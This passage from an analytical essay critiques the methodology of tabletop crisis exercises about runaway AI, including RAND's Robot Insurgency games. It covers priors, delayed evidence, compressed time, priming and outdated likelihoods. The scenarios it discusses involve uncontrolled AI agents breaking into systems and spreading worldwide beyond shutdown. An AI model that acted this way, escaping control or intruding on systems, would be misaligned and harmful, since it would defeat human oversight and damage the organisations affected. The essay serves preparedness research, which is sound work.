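A benchmark of 15% depends on the designers' assumptions, although it looks like a measurement. Organisers should worry if the figure appears outside the exercise, for instance in a board paper as the company's risk from AI agents.

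Describing probabilities in words instead of numbers has the same problem. Friedman had some officials use standard phrases instead of percentages, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. It is more useful to check which decisions depend on the assumptions. In the running example, the designers gave AI agents a prior of 5%, but they could also have defended 1% or 10%.

| Prior for AI agents | After the first inject | After the last inject |
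|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 43% |
| 5% | 15% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 89% |

The threshold for isolating the data centre was 10%. Players should isolate it after the last inject whichever prior is right, but after the first inject the correct decision depends on the prior. The drill can therefore teach players to calculate 15% from the figures they received, but it can't show that a real company should isolate its data centre at that point. The facilitator can show this table during the debrief.

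The question may also be unclear. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues observed players who meant different things by AGI, so averaging their probabilities would have combined answers to different questions. The facilitator should therefore ask two players to explain what would make the statement true before collecting estimates.

#### Updates that arrive on schedule

If each turn lasts half an hour, players who do nothing still get new evidence within 30 minutes. They may start waiting for the next inject instead of sending someone to look for answers. In a real incident, the forensic result may come late or not at all.

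A delay in getting a test result can change which decision is right. After the first inject, the probability that AI agents were responsible was 15%. Assuming each day's delay did $50 million of damage if they were, waiting until the next day for a decisive test cost the provider $13.5 million on average. If the result takes five days, the average cost is 0.15 × (40 + 250), or $43.5 million, which is more than the $40 million cost of isolating the data centre immediately.

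Designers can prepare players for delays and gaps in information by including a turn with no news, a report that arrives late and a promised result that never comes. Players should then set a time to stop waiting.

#### Days compressed into minutes

Compressing time lets players cover several stages of a crisis in one session, but it also removes tiredness, shift changes and forgetting. If a team works through a fictional week and its after-action report contains nothing about staffing, the team has probably missed some of the difficulties of a real week.

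Pegasus reduced this problem by spreading its core days over six weeks. A company could play one half-hour turn a day from Monday to Friday. It could also replace half the players between turns and give the newcomers only the decision log. If the newcomers' estimates differ widely from those of the players they replaced, the log probably leaves out something important.

A drill can also move too slowly. Some attackers use stolen credentials within about eight minutes, and a half-hour turn gives defenders far too long to respond to them. The facilitator should run the first few minutes of a fast attack in real time.

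#### Players primed to expect a crisis

Players invited to an exercise on runaway AI have a reason to suspect AI agents before the first inject. Drills that over-represent disasters strengthen this suspicion. Evaluators can check for it by asking players, immediately after the briefing, how likely it is that an AI agent caused the event. If players have just read that AI agents cause 5% of such events but estimate 20%, they are probably responding to the invitation.

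Players who expect an incident may declare one sooner in a drill than they would at work. A neutral title, such as "service disruption exercise", would reduce this effect a little, and including sessions without an incident would reduce it more, but neither would make players behave exactly as they would on an ordinary workday. A team that declares an incident after 20 minutes in a drill might take two days at work, so managers should check how long staff took to handle real alerts before relying on the drill's times.

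#### Scenarios overtaken by new AI capabilities

The players of Robot Insurgency met in spring 2025 to respond to a simulated crisis set in late 2025 or early 2026. RAND told them to assume that technology would not have changed much by then. That period has passed, and designers now have a real case of AI agents breaking into another company's systems, the Hugging Face attack.

The likelihoods behind the injects can also become outdated, which is harder to notice. In the running example, activity at machine speed counts as evidence for uncontrolled AI agents because the designers thought it would appear in only 20% of cases involving criminals and 40% of those involving states. CISA's warning in November 2026 suggests that attackers increasingly use AI agents themselves. If both figures rose to 80%, the first inject would raise the probability of uncontrolled agents from 5% to 6% instead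 of 15%. With the other likelihoods unchanged, the final estimate would be 64% instead of 79%. Players who had practised with the old figures would read too much into the speed of an attack.

If an expert reads an inject and says that anyone could do that now, the exercise may be out of date. Designers should date every likelihood estimate and ask a few experts to redo it before each session. They can usually keep the list of explanations and the decisions, and change only the injects and the likelihoods.

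### What 26 games can establish

RAND has combined observations from 26 games it held between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios, two of which concerned energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. RAND identified the main issues, the capabilities and playbooks players wanted, and their other recommendations for a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse.

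If a question comes up in every game, other groups will probably raise it too. A standard 95% confidence calculation implies that at least 89% of similar groups would raise a question that arose in all 26 games, and at least 55% would raise one that arose in all of five games with the same scenario. These figures assume that the groups are a random sample, but RAND's earlier groups came from invitations and recommendations.

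A disagreement that recurs across exercises can be useful to a government. Shenk and colleagues report that in ten runs of RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, with 119 participants in total, players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. Officials can expect the same argument in a real crisis and ask for an analysis beforehand.

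Some of the agreement may come from the format. In the Robot Insurgency games, players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs presented, so the designers had already suggested many of the options. Smith and colleagues also had notetakers record key issues, capabilities and playbooks, including those that the discussion only implied. A notetaker with these instructions will find examples in almost any conversation. RAND could have a second analyst classify the notes independently and report how often the two analysts agree, as Skryabina and colleagues did with two of their interviews.

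RAND can't learn how likely an event is by running more games, because the designers decide that the event will happen. The games also can't show which response would succeed. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the AI agents have spread around the world by the second turn, whatever the players recommended in the first.

Smith and colleagues hope that running a single scenario enough times will eventually let them judge which policies are best. More runs would show more precisely what officials recommend, but a thousand groups could agree on a shutdown that would fail in practice. To compare policies, RAND would need outside evidence about their effects, such as tests of how quickly engineers can disconnect a data centre. Girven expects the games to show how the quality of decisions changes as AI advances faster. To measure this, RAND would also need a standard for a good decision, which exploratory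 games usually lack.

A single game can reveal a gap in one organisation. If nobody in the room knows who is allowed to disconnect the data centre, the organisation can decide the next morning, without running another 25 games.
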